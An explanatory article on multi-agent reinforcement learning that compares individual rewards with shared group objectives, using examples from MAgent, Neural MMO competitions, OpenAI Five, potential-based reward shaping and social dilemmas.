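# Training large groups of learning agents on shared objectives instead of individual rewards

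## Agents, rewards and group objectives

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents in one environment, where each adjusts its behaviour to obtain more reward. The agents may be warehouse robots, characters in a game, relays in a radio network or language models working on parts of one job. A many-agent system has hundreds of agents or more. In most systems of that size, the designers reward each agent for its own results, even when they care about what the whole group achieves. They do this because of how learning algorithms use rewards.

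### Learning from a reward

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation, which is what it can sense of the environment's current state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent picks actions using a rule called its policy, nowadays usually a neural network. Training aims for a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over time with later ones counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one.

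An agent learns about its own behaviour only through the return, the total reward that follows an action, and is not told which action was correct. REINFORCE, one of the oldest methods, plays out an episode, adds up the rewards that followed each action, and adjusts the network to make that action more likely, in proportion to the return. Actions with large returns therefore become more likely relative to actions with small ones.

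The reward goes to the learning algorithm, not to the agent. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) stresses that a policy in these models takes observations as input, never rewards, so a trained agent can run in an environment that has no rewards. A designer can therefore compute rewards from information that the agents will never have.

### Several agents, one environment

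The standard model for several learners is the Markov game, which Littman adopted from game theory in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. Agent *i* receives reward rᵢ, which can depend on the other agents' actions, and tries to maximise its own discounted sum of rewards. The agents' rewards can be related to one another in any way. Littman's experiments used a two-player football game in which one side's gain was the other's loss.

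At the opposite end, in the fully cooperative case, all agents receive the same reward R. If each agent also sees only part of the state, the model is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, motivate it with two robots pushing a box. Communicating takes time that the robots could spend pushing, so between messages each must decide what to do from its own sensor readings. Formally, each agent has its own set of possible observations and its own policy, which maps its observation history to an action.

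An *individual reward*, also called a local or selfish reward, is based on what one agent did or obtained. A *group objective* is a single score for what the whole group achieves, regardless of which agents achieved it. A *shared reward* gives every agent that full score, and many papers call it a global or team reward. Distinguishing the objective from the reward is useful because a designer can measure success by a group objective and still reward the agents in some other way.

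The group objective is often the sum of the individual rewards, but it does not have to be. In *All learning is local*, Chang, Ho and Kaelbling trained mobile radio relays on the performance of the whole network, which depends on which relays are within range of each other and is not divided into a separate reward for each relay.

### The door

One example has three agents, A, B and C, and a door that stays open only while one of them holds it. A can either pick up one item on its own side or hold the door so that B and C can go through and collect two items each.

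| A's action | A collects | B and C collect | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the item | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Holds the door | 0 | 4 | 4 |

If the designer rewards each agent for the items it collects, agent A gets 1 for picking up and 0 for holding. A learns to pick up, so the group ends with one item instead of four, and further training only reinforces this choice. Under a shared reward, A gets 1 for picking up and 4 for holding, so it can learn that holding is better after trying each action once.

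That assumes B and C walk through. If each does so with probability *p*, holding the door is worth 4*p* on average, which beats picking up the item only when *p* is above a quarter. Early in training, when agents act mostly at random, A may settle on its single item before B and C discover the doorway. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) describes the same problem in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters get 4 each if both hunt the stag, but a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets nothing. A hare is worth at least 2 whatever the partner does. Agents that learn while their partners are still unreliable tend to settle on hunting hares.

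The designer could also keep the individual rewards and adjust them, for example by giving A two points for holding the door. This is *reward engineering*, in which the designer chooses by hand which events earn reward, how much, for whom and when in training. It works here because the designer already knows what A ought to do, but A would now hold the door whether or not anybody came through.

Suppose the environment also contains 200 other agents, out of A's sight, and each collects one item per episode on average, with a standard deviation of one, independently of the rest. The group total averages 204 when A holds the door and 201 when it doesn't. But the total also varies between episodes for reasons unrelated to A, with a standard deviation of about 14 items (the square root of 200).

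If A compares one episode of holding with one episode of picking up, the gap between the two totals has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 20, so the worse action comes out ahead more than two times in five. To reduce the standard error of that gap to 1.5, half the size of the effect, A needs roughly 180 episodes of each action. With 2,000 other agents, it needs about 1,800. Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved a worst-case bound with the same growth for any algorithm that learns from a global reward alone. A's individual reward is still 1 against 0, as clear as it was with three agents, but it still favours the wrong action.

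The calculation above understates A's difficulty in one respect, because it assumes that the 200 other agents behave the same way on average throughout. In practice they would be learning too. Chang and colleagues model the global reward, from a single agent's point of view, as that agent's own contribution plus a drifting noise term that represents everyone else. They compare the situation to taking lessons in a large class where the teacher comments only on the class as a whole. In one experiment they put ten agents in a small grid world where no agent could interfere with another, and gave each the sum of all ten rewards. The agents used ordinary Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each situation. About half found the best policy. When the other half caught up, the total reward rose, the early finishers' estimates became inaccurate, and their performance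 collapsed. Chang and colleagues say that these agents "unlearn" good behaviour. Because the ten tasks were entirely separate, the collapse must have come from the shared reward rather than from poor coordination.

In a large group, agents face the problem of *credit assignment*, which is working out how much each agent's actions contributed to a shared result. Albrecht and colleagues distinguish this from the older, temporal problem of finding which of an agent's own past actions led to a reward. In their example, three robots try to lift an item. Two of them are strong enough to lift it together, and the third contributes nothing. All three receive +1, so the algorithm reinforces the third robot's useless attempt along with the useful ones. Individual rewards do not remove the problem. If agent B is rewarded for collecting two items while agent A holds the door, B's reward does not reflect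 A's contribution.

In a large group, individual rewards are easy to learn from but may lead agents away from the group's objective, while a shared reward matches that objective but is hard to learn from. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, show this tradeoff in level-based foraging, a grid game in which collecting some items takes several agents at once. They ran the same algorithm with each kind of reward in two scenarios. Training with the shared reward converged in both. Training with individual rewards was faster, especially with many agents, but could settle on inferior policies where the task demanded cooperation.

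Individual rewards don't always conflict with the group's interest. In a two-agent version of the same game, Albrecht and colleagues gave each agent a third of a point for every item it helped to collect. Agents that each learned separately, using their own rewards, found the best joint plan, which took 13 steps. Individual rewards matched the group's interest there because every agent whose help was necessary got something for it, whereas agent A gets nothing for its part at the door.

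Amato recounts a result of Peshkin and colleagues: if all agents run REINFORCE at the same time on the shared reward, each using only its own observations, their separate updates together amount to one step of gradient ascent on the group's expected return. This guarantees that training converges to a local optimum, but in that optimum the agents may never help one another, for example by holding a door. An update that is right on average can also be wrong in most of the episodes a designer is able to run.

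### Payment, sight and control

Who is rewarded, what each agent sees and who controls the agents are separate design choices, though descriptions of these systems often conflate them. A shared reward determines only the first.

Even with a single reward, the difficulty of computing the best possible behaviour over a fixed number of steps depends heavily on what the agents can see. When one decision-maker sees the full state, the problem is solvable in polynomial time. When it has only a partial view, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means exponential time. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents, each with a separate partial view, the problem is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists and the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time. Agents with perfectly aligned rewards can therefore still have a very hard problem, purely because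 they see different things. This result does not rule out learning methods, which aim for much less than the exact optimum.

The simplest arrangement in principle is a central controller, a single policy that takes in every agent's observations and chooses every agent's action. It evaluates combinations of actions as a whole, so it doesn't need to work out which agent deserves credit, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of agents. With six actions each, three agents have 216 joint actions, five have 7,776, and for a thousand agents the number has 779 digits. A central controller therefore has to build up the joint action piece by piece. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, did this and commanded all its units as one agent. The number of agents is partly the designer's choice, since the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark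 built on the same game, treats each unit as a separate agent.

In *independent learning*, the other extreme, each agent learns from its own observations, actions and rewards, and treats all the others as part of the environment. This avoids a set of joint actions that multiplies with each added agent, but each agent's environment now seems to change as the others learn. The reward can be individual or shared. Chang's ten grid-world agents, for example, learned independently from a shared reward.

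Most current methods use *centralised training with decentralised execution*, in which training can use information about the whole group, but each agent later acts on its own observations. A common form trains a critic, a second network that estimates the return from all the agents' observations, and discards it after training. The idea goes back to the theory of team decisions in the 1950s. In *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, Amato (2024) says that, to his knowledge, nobody has formally defined the approach, and he counts as centralised anything used in learning that the agents will not have when they act. By his account, despite the extra information, centralised critics often do about as well as separate ones, sometimes worse, and they become harder to train as the number of agents grows.

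*Parameter sharing* means using one network as the policy for many agents, with each agent's own observations as input. It makes large groups practical to train, because every agent's experience updates the same network. The agents can still behave differently because their observations differ. An agent next to the door observes something the others don't, and the network can learn to output "hold" for that observation. Designers sometimes add an identifying number to each agent's input to encourage such specialisation. Amato classes the technique as centralised training because the agents pool their data.

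Agents that share a network do not necessarily share an objective. A thousand agents can run on identical parameters while the algorithm rewards each one for beating the other 999. In large simulated worlds such as MAgent and Neural MMO, agents with a shared network commonly learn from individual rewards.

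## How MAgent and Neural MMO reward and inform their agents

Most research on multi-agent reinforcement learning has used a handful of agents. In *Collective Intelligence for Deep Learning*, Ha and Tang (2021) surveyed attempts to borrow ideas from ant colonies, swarms and societies. They pointed out that the most common "multi-agent" environments had only two or four agents, which learned by playing against copies of themselves (self-play). They wanted the field to study groups of thousands or millions. The exceptions they described include two platforms, MAgent and Neural MMO, which can simulate hundreds of agents or more in one world and by default reward each agent individually.

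### MAgent and its reward language

*MAgent* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2017) presents a gridworld, a flat map of square cells, in which each agent observes its surroundings and can move, turn or attack. The simulator can host up to a million agents on a single GPU server, largely because they share one network, but each army in the paper's battle demonstration had only hundreds of soldiers. To make the agents less alike, Zheng and colleagues also trained an embedding of each agent's ID. This embedding is a list of numbers that the network receives along with the observation.

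In MAgent, designers set rewards in a small description language. They define an event as a logical expression, joining conditions with "and", "or" and "not", and the engine rewards the agents involved whenever the expression is true. The Farama Foundation maintains a successor, MAgent2, that keeps this scheme. According to the foundation's *Config* page, an event can be an agent attacking or killing another, dying, or standing at a given position or inside a given area. Each rule specifies the receivers and the amounts, and any receiver the designer has not fixed in advance must be one of the agents in the event.

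A designer could use this language to reward agent A for holding the door, by writing a rule that rewards any agent standing at the door while another is in the room behind it. The Farama Foundation's *Tiger Deer* task has a similar rule. Twenty tigers hunt 101 deer, and a tiger earns a reward only if two tigers attack a deer in the same step. With this rule, the designers gave the tigers a reason to hunt together.

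Zheng and colleagues trained agents in three games, mainly using a version of DQN (Q-learning with a neural network) in which agents share a network. In *pursuit*, predators earn rewards for attacking prey. They learned to surround the prey and lock it in place, which let them collect rewards at every step. In *gathering*, agents earn rewards for eating and can kill rivals to keep the food for themselves. They learned to rush for the food and to attack each other when they came close. In *battle*, two armies learned through self-play to encircle their opponents and to fight what Zheng and colleagues call guerrilla warfare.

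The MAgent paper, which accompanied a live demonstration, describes these behaviours but doesn't count how often they occurred or compare different rewards. The pursuit result is easy to explain without a group objective, because a predator that helps surround the prey is also close enough to attack it, so every helper earns something. Individual rewards worked in level-based foraging for the same reason.

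Small changes to the rules can make cooperation much less attractive. In the Farama Foundation's *Gather* task, 495 agents compete for a limited supply of food. An agent needs five attacks to break down a piece of food but only one to kill a rival. The Farama Foundation expects the agents to attack one another only once food becomes scarce.

### What a soldier earns in battle

In MAgent2's version of the battle game, 81 red and 81 blue soldiers meet on a map of 45 by 45 cells. The Farama Foundation's *Battle* page lists five rewards: 5 for killing an opponent, 0.2 for attacking an opponent, −0.1 for any attack, −0.1 for dying and −0.005 for every step. The attack penalty is meant to discourage soldiers from attacking empty cells. When several rewards apply in the same step, the environment adds them.

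| What happens to a soldier in one step | Rewards that apply | Net reward |
|---|---|---|
| It moves or waits | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| It attacks an empty cell | −0.005 − 0.1 | −0.105 |
| It hits an opponent | −0.005 − 0.1 + 0.2 | 0.095 |
| It kills an opponent | −0.005 − 0.1 + 0.2 + 5 | 5.095 |
| It dies without attacking | −0.005 − 0.1 | −0.105 |
| Its army wins | no additional reward | 0 |

A soldier has 10 health points, loses 2 with each hit and recovers 0.1 per turn, so killing one takes at least five hits. The documentation defines the kill reward as the reward "gained for killing this type of agent" and doesn't mention sharing it with soldiers who did earlier damage, so the soldier who lands the last blow apparently gets all 5 points. If five soldiers hit the same opponent once each, four of them earn 0.095 and the last earns 5.095, about 54 times as much for the same amount of damage.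 This favours soldiers that arrive late to a fight. It may also help the army a little, because it draws soldiers towards wounded opponents.

A soldier loses 0.1 reward for dying, the same as for attacking an empty cell. Dying also ends its chance of further kills, so a soldier likely to get some has a reason to stay alive. A soldier far from any fighting loses the same amount by surviving another 20 steps.

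Agents get no reward for winning. According to the Farama Foundation's *Key Concepts* page, the game ends once all the agents of either team have died, and the default settings also stop it after 1,000 steps. A soldier that guards a flank, or lures opponents away from its neighbours, loses 0.005 a step and gets nothing if its army wins as a result. It is in the same position as agent A at the door. The Farama Foundation notes that agents are rewarded for their own performance and not for their neighbours', "so coordination is difficult". It makes the same remark about its *Battlefield* task, which has the same rewards but only 12 soldiers a side, so the conflict between individual and group interests doesn't depend on having a large army.

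Giving every soldier the sum of all 81 rewards would make the reward shared, but it would not make it a reward for winning. Each dead opponent would add 5 to the sum, and each dead comrade would subtract 0.1. On those two terms alone, an army could lose 49 soldiers for a single kill and still have a positive total. An army that wiped out its opponents with one soldier left would get only 8 points less, out of roughly 400, than one that lost no soldiers.

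The soldiers' observations are local as well. Each soldier sees a square of 13 by 13 cells, about 8% of the map, in five layers: one for obstacles, two for the positions and health of its own side, and two for those of the other side. A minimap, off by default, adds the soldier's own position and a coarse map of each army's density. A second option adds the agent's ID, its last action and its last reward. A policy trained with this second option still needs rewards as input after training, unlike the policies in the standard models that Amato describes.

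A soldier can directly observe most of what its rewards depend on, because attacks reach only nearby cells. But without the minimap, a soldier far from the others cannot tell whether its army has 70 members left or 7. The environment provides the full map separately, so a designer could feed it to a centralised critic during training.

### Neural MMO and the reward for staying alive

Neural MMO takes its rules from massively multiplayer online games, in which many players gather resources and fight in one persistent world. Suarez, Du and colleagues contrasted it with platforms such as MAgent, whose rewards they called hard-coded (*Neural MMO*, 2019). They later explained that researchers who hard-code rewards often care more about studying emergent behaviour than about having agents learn it from scratch (*Neural MMO v1.3*, 2020).

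In the 2019 version of Neural MMO, an agent's only reward was 1 for each time step it stayed alive. It needed food and water to survive. Food came from forest tiles, which ran out and then had a 2.5% chance per step of growing back, so agents had to compete for it. They could also attack one another. Each agent observed the terrain within a fixed distance and the position, health, food and water of any agents there.

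A Neural MMO world held up to 128 agents at once, divided into as many as eight populations, each with its own shared network. An agent's lifetime depends on how capable its rivals are, so average lifetimes from separate experiments would have been a poor measure of skill. Suarez and colleagues therefore ran a tournament that merged populations from different experiments into one world and compared how long their members survived. Agents from larger groups always did better. Both the training reward and the tournament ranking were based on individual survival.

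The tournaments could not separate the effect of more agents from that of more populations, since every additional population brought 16 more agents. Further runs on a fixed map varied the two independently. The group explored more of the map when it had more agents, and populations tended to settle in separate regions when there were more of them. The effect on exploration was harder to see when the maps varied at random.

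Because the reward was simple, much of the hand design went into the rules of the game instead. Suarez and colleagues reported balancing the game's settings over several rounds, and argued that competition between agents is a "curriculum magnifier" rather than a curriculum in itself. If a skill brings no advantage in the environment, competition gives agents no reason to learn it.

In *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research*, Suarez, Du and colleagues (2021) extended the platform to 1,024 agents and added equipment and computer-controlled characters. They also changed the default reward to −1 for dying and 0 otherwise. An agent that lived for T steps used to have a return of 1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹ = (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), and now has a return of −γᵀ. The objective is still the same, because for a given discount factor γ, anything that raises one return also raises the other.

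With up to 256 agents on a map and only this reward, the agents first learned to forage and explore, and then to fight. Later they learned to target passive computer-controlled characters, which do not fight back and drop equipment when they die. None of these skills was rewarded directly. But average lifetime fell as agents learned to fight, because each agent had more dangerous neighbours. If the designers had set the total time all agents spent alive as the group objective, the group would have become worse at it while its members became more capable.

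The trained agents still played poorly. In worlds containing only agents of the same type, trained foragers on small maps survived for 132 steps on average, against 252 for a scripted forager that searched for the best nearby food and water. On large maps the figures were 356 and 3,224. Training with up to 1,024 agents produced similar behaviour to training with 256, but was less stable, and the policies deteriorated if training continued too long.

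In the 2021 paper, Suarez and colleagues also tried sharing rewards within teams of four, with 128 agents in a world. The agents learned nothing significant until the researchers prevented teammates from attacking one another and added a separate reward for attacking other agents. Even then, teams merely split into pairs that fought other pairs, a strategy the researchers did not find compelling. They reported no matching run with individual rewards, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty came from sharing. Team size is unlikely to be the main explanation, since only four agents shared each reward.

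Their example code contains a compromise between the two kinds of reward. It comes from OpenAI Five, a system that played the five-a-side game Dota 2, and uses a "team spirit" setting α between 0 and 1:

reward = α × (−deaths in the team ÷ team size) + (1 − α) × (−1 if the agent itself died)

At α = 0, an agent loses reward only for its own death, and at α = 1 it loses the same amount for every death in its team. In a team of four with α = 0.5, an agent loses 0.625 when it dies and 0.125 when a teammate dies.

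Users of the platform could also train agents on achievements, such as obtaining a first piece of armour, defeating three players or crossing the whole map. Each achievement earned points only once per episode, which Suarez and colleagues expected to make the exact point values less important. They acknowledged that both the tasks and the points were specific to the game. To compare policies, they recommended tournaments and a skill rating rather than average reward, which can fall even while every agent improves.

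### The 2022 competition: a score for teams

*The NeurIPS 2022 Neural MMO Challenge* (Liu, Suarez and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that did have a group objective. Each game had 16 teams of eight agents. A team earned half a point for every opponent its members finished off. It also earned points for how long its last member stayed alive, with 10 for the team that lasted longest, 6 for the next, 5 for the one after that, and so on down to zero. A team that outlived the others and killed five opponents scored 12.5. The score did not depend on which members made the kills, and a team could lose seven of its eight agents without losing survival points, except in a tie.

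The organisers also let each agent observe its teammates' information, which they acknowledged departs from the usual definition of multi-agent learning. They ranked entrants against built-in opponents by the share of games in which a team came first. For games between entrants, they used TrueSkill, a rating that takes into account where every team finishes.

Entrants could submit learned or scripted policies. The organisers first trained their own learned opponents with general rewards for basic skills, such as attacking, gathering and escaping a deadly fog that closes in during the game, rather than on the final score alone. These agents fought well but did not cooperate well, so the organisers trained them further with an additional reward to produce a more cooperative version. They also trained the original agents with added penalties, which produced a cautious version that never attacked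 a stronger rival first. Only three entrants beat these opponents in all ten games.

An entrant called realikun won every track, with a policy that killed more opponents than its closest rivals did. Most entrants tried to secure the survival points by staying out of fights. Liu and colleagues suggest that avoiding fights left these teams too weak for the fighting that became unavoidable late in the game. Their paper doesn't list realikun's training rewards, but an entrant in the following year's competition borrowed several elements of realikun's reward design. The best-known success on this group score therefore also relied on hand-chosen rewards.

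### The 2023 competition: a task for each agent

The next competition had no team score. *Results of the NeurIPS 2023 Neural MMO Competition on Multi-task Reinforcement Learning* (Choe, Suárez and colleagues, August 2025) reports that each of the 128 agents in a game had its own task, such as reaching a location, acquiring an item or defeating other agents. The organisers supplied 1,297 training tasks and ranked policies by the share of 63 evaluation tasks that their agents completed. Only about 2% of the evaluation tasks matched a training task exactly. In the final, nine policies shared a world, each controlling 14 agents independently.

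By default, agents received small rewards for progress on their task and another for completing it. For hard tasks, these rewards came too rarely for the agents to learn much from them. Four of the five best entrants changed the reward function.

| Entry | Evaluation tasks completed in the final | Rewards besides those for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Takeru (joint winner) | 25.21% | Causing varied game events, such as buying, selling or doing damage |
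| Yao Feng (joint winner) | 24.88% | Health, highest skill, defence, damage done and gold |
| Saidinesh | 12.56% | Kills, skill levels, harvesting, varied movement, and giving away items or gold |
| Mori | 10.61% | Health, recovery, game events and exploration |
| Jimyhzhu | 10.07% | The organisers' default settings |
| Organisers' baseline | 6.39% | The organisers' default settings |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards, because the entrants changed other things too. Jimyhzhu, for example, scored well above the baseline with the default rewards and a modified network. The joint winners disagreed about one of the organisers' ready-made bonuses, which rewarded agents for exploring different game events. Takeru's developers found that it helped with many kinds of task, but Yao Feng found it of little use. Mori's developer meant to penalise dying, but a coding error turned the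 penalty into a reward of 0.02, which seemed to help.

Both winning entries disabled the actions for giving items and gold to other agents. Takeru's developers explained that these actions were no help in a competition that did not consider teamwork. Saidinesh instead gave agents a bonus of 0.03 for giving something away and a channel for communicating with each other, and completed half as many tasks as the winners. Many other differences between the entries could explain that gap. Still, the winners' choice was reasonable, because the ranking gave an agent nothing for helping another with its task.

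Before the final, the organisers tested each policy in a world where it controlled all 128 agents. Takeru completed 17.09% of tasks there, compared with 25.21% in the final, where most of its opponents were weaker. Choe and colleagues explain that strong opponents can interfere with an agent's task. The 17.09% is an average over a whole population, so it is the closest thing in this competition to a group score, but none of the top five entries reported rewarding agents for raising it. In the same test, policies ranked in a similar order by tasks completed and by average lifespan, with a correlation of 0.91 across 86 submissions. Although the tasks varied, how well a policy did still depended heavily on keeping its agents alive.

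### Total rewards, wins and group scores

Papers that use the battle task often change its rewards or size. *SCoUT* (2026), which proposes a method for communication between agents, keeps the default rewards but gives soldiers a view radius of three cells, compared with six for a 13-by-13 view. It includes battles of 64 against 64 and trains the red army against a blue army with a fixed, pretrained policy. *Multi Type Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes larger changes. It uses four armies and gives a reward of 80, 90 or 100 for a kill, depending on the victim's army. One kill there earns as much as 16 to 20 kills under the default rewards, so total rewards from the two papers can't be meaningfully compared.

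Even under identical rewards, an army's total reward and its win rate measure different things. If an army kills 80 opponents and then loses its last soldier, it has earned 400 points for kills, while the army that beat it has earned 405. Total reward barely distinguishes the loser from the winner. Win rate does, but it depends on the choice of opponent. Reporting a win rate also doesn't change the training, since the soldiers still learned from their own hits and kills.

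Softmax's *Magent Battle*, an online league for AI policies, scores each army as a group. It uses the same 81-against-81 battle as MAgent2, but the army with more soldiers left at the end wins the game.

Each player in Softmax's league is a policy that commands one army. It receives its soldiers' observations and gives an order to each of nine squads every 20 steps, and a fixed program turns those orders into the soldiers' actions. Because one policy commands the whole army, the army's score is also that policy's individual score, and the league does not have to divide credit among 81 soldiers. Each player in the Lux AI contests similarly controls several units.

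## How per-agent rewards are designed by hand, and how they fail the group

### Paying for events

A designer who rewards agents individually usually starts with a list of events and an amount for each. MAgent's battle game has five entries on its list. OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 system whose "team spirit" setting Neural MMO's example code borrows, had 21. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes each try to destroy the main building in the other's base. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a policy that wins, but a game lasts about 20,000 steps, and a win at the end gives little indication of which steps mattered. They therefore also rewarded things that human players generally agree are good. Six of their entries show the range:

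| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | All five heroes |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | All five heroes |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero that gains it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The killer |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that dies |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | The hero in the wrong lane |

Killing an enemy carries a penalty of −0.6, but the kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, which earn their own rewards, so the penalty only reduces the total. A designer can't set such amounts one at a time, because a single action often triggers several of them.

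Berner and colleagues multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. Heroes grow much stronger during a game, so without this correction the learning would have concentrated on the late stages, where most of the reward was. A barracks is worth more than winning before this correction, but only about 1.3 after 30 minutes of play.

Berner and colleagues added the lane penalty because the agents had learned to move as a group of five along one of the map's three lanes. This worked well in the short term but gave up the resources in the other two. The researchers assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for leaving. When they later compared training with and without the assignments, they found little benefit.

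They also ran a small test that rewarded agents only for the result of the game, not for events during it. The agents reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where random play is 0, a scripted bot is about 100, and the version that beat the world champions is 254. They needed far more experience to reach that level than agents trained with event rewards. Up to that level, event rewards saved training time but weren't necessary.

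Training on event rewards can also miss changes that would win more games. While debugging, a member of the team found that the network won about 55% of games against the unmodified version when 128 of its parameters were set to zero. Berner and colleagues believe training had missed this change because it raised the win rate but left the event rewards about the same.

### Hints on the way to a goal

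*Reward shaping* means adding rewards for progress towards a goal. The danger is that the agent collects these extra rewards and neglects the goal. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of a football robot that gets rewards for scoring and for reaching the ball. The rewards for reaching the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of hint that avoids this. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, it receives an extra reward of

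γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode, each potential enters the discounted sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Only −Φ(*s*₀), for the starting state, remains, provided the potential is zero when the episode ends. The agent cannot influence its starting state, so the hints change every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved the converse: any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

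Suppose Φ is 1 when agent A stands at the door and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. A gains 0.9 on arriving, loses 0.1 for each step it stays and loses 1 when it leaves. After discounting, these amounts add up to zero however long A stays. In a talk on the paper, Klassen (2016) recounts a well-known failure in which Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle-riding agent, rewarded for approaching its goal, learned to ride in circles. A potential prevents this failure because the gains and losses around a complete circle also cancel.

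The guarantee covers which policy is best, not how quickly an agent finds it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out that the benefit of shaping depends on the agent's initial estimates and the environment's rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can increase it. At γ = 0.9, raising every potential by 10 lowers the reward at every step by 1. The ranking of policies stays the same, but an agent whose initial estimates are zero now rates each action it tries below those it hasn't tried, so it explores more.

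Berner and colleagues modelled their rewards loosely on potentials but acknowledged that the guarantee did not apply to them. For example, a hero in OpenAI Five earned a reward for gaining gold and kept that reward after losing or spending the gold. If gold had counted towards a potential, the hero would have had to give the reward back.

With several learners, the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do, so the guarantee must be restated. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent can increase its return by changing only its own policy. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2011 that potential-based hints leave the set of Nash equilibria unchanged, even if each agent has a different potential. As before, this is because the hints shift all of an agent's returns by the same constant when the other agents' policies are fixed.

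The potential can still change which equilibrium the agents reach. In the Stag Hunt, it is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt the stag, and another for both to hunt hares. A potential that is higher near the stag may lead them to the better equilibrium, but a badly chosen one may lead them to the worse. The theorem is also less useful for large groups, since it doesn't cover agents that never settle into an equilibrium. Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that equilibrium methods do not scale well with the number of agents.

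Potentials preserve bad incentives as well as good ones. With individual rewards, picking up its item remains A's best policy whatever potential the designer chooses. Potentials can help agents find behaviour their rewards already favour, but to make A hold the door, the designer has to change what A is rewarded for.

### Mixing an agent's reward with its team's

Team spirit makes that change by giving each agent part of what its teammates earn. If hero *i* earns rᵢ from events and the average over its team is r̄, its final reward is

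rᵢ′ = (1 − τ) rᵢ + τ r̄

where τ is the team spirit, the α of Neural MMO's version. When one hero earns 1 and its teammates earn nothing, a τ of 0.5 leaves that hero with 0.6 and gives the others 0.1 each. The team's total stays the same, so mixing only redistributes it.

At the door, agent A's mixed reward is 1 − 2τ/3 for picking up its item and 4τ/3 for holding, assuming that B and C walk through. Holding is better once τ exceeds one half, but this threshold depends on group size. With 200 other agents included in the average, A's own item still counts almost fully towards its reward, while its share of B's and C's four items is tiny, so τ must exceed about 0.985. In a large group, a mix that looks even can therefore leave an agent's incentives almost as selfish as before. Averaging over a small team avoids this, but the designer then has to know which agents affect one another.

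Berner and colleagues wanted the heroes to act for the whole team, which means a τ of 1. They started with a lower τ because it gives each hero a clearer reward for learning to move and fight, which makes credit assignment easier. A τ of 0 worked best at the very start of training, up to a rating of about 125. Values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and 0.5 gave the largest speed-up at ratings of 150 and 175. They expected a τ of 1 to be best later on, but they tested only early training.

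In the main run, the team raised τ to 1 during training. They had also tried drawing it at random for each game from four values and letting the agents observe it, but soon stopped because it didn't help. The timing of the increase may have helped by chance. When the team trained a new system from scratch with every item available from the start, its skill fell as the agents began to use the Divine Rapier, a valuable item that drops when its owner dies and that enemies can pick up. Berner and colleagues suggest that the original agents avoided this problem because the Rapier was introduced in November 2018, five months into their run, when τ was already 1.

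OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, two games to none in April 2019. Its win is good evidence that a designer can start training with mostly individual rewards and end with rewards averaged fully across the team. But OpenAI Five had only five agents, all running copies of the same network on nearly identical observations, which makes coordination much easier than it is for hundreds of soldiers that each see a small part of a map.

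### Social dilemmas and free-riding

In a *social dilemma*, each agent gains by an action that leaves everyone worse off if they all take it. Suppose two agents harvest the same patch of food, which grows back only if they leave some of it. Each can take a little or take all it can. The first number in each cell is the agent's reward and the second is its partner's:

| | Partner takes a little | Partner takes all it can |
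|---|---|---|
| Agent takes a little | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent takes all it can | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent that takes everything gets 4 instead of 3 if its partner is restrained, and 1 instead of 0 if its partner is not. The partner faces the same choice, so two agents that learn well from individual rewards end up with 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. Potential-based hints cannot help, because both agents taking everything is the only equilibrium. Mixing does help, since for any τ above one half, restraint gives an agent a higher reward whatever its partner does.

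*Emergent Coalitions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ševčík, 2026) describes experiments by Leibo and colleagues in which a small change to the rewards in a harvesting game turned peaceful agents aggressive. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more likely to become aggressive when food was scarce, because removing a rival increases later rewards.

*Free-riding* means benefiting from something shared while leaving others to provide it. For example, ten agents might each be able to guard a field. Each guard loses 1 unit of reward and saves food worth 3, which all ten share equally. A guard gets back only 0.3, so guarding lowers its own reward by 0.7 while raising the group's total by 2. If all ten guard, each ends up with 2, but an agent that stops while the others continue gets 2.7. If none guard, they all get 0.

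The incentive to free-ride grows with the size of the group. In a group of two, a guard recovers 1.5 of the 3 units, which is more than it loses by guarding. In a group of a hundred, it recovers only 0.03. Under a fully shared reward, guarding adds 2 to each agent's reward at any group size, so no agent has an incentive to free-ride, though the credit assignment problem remains.

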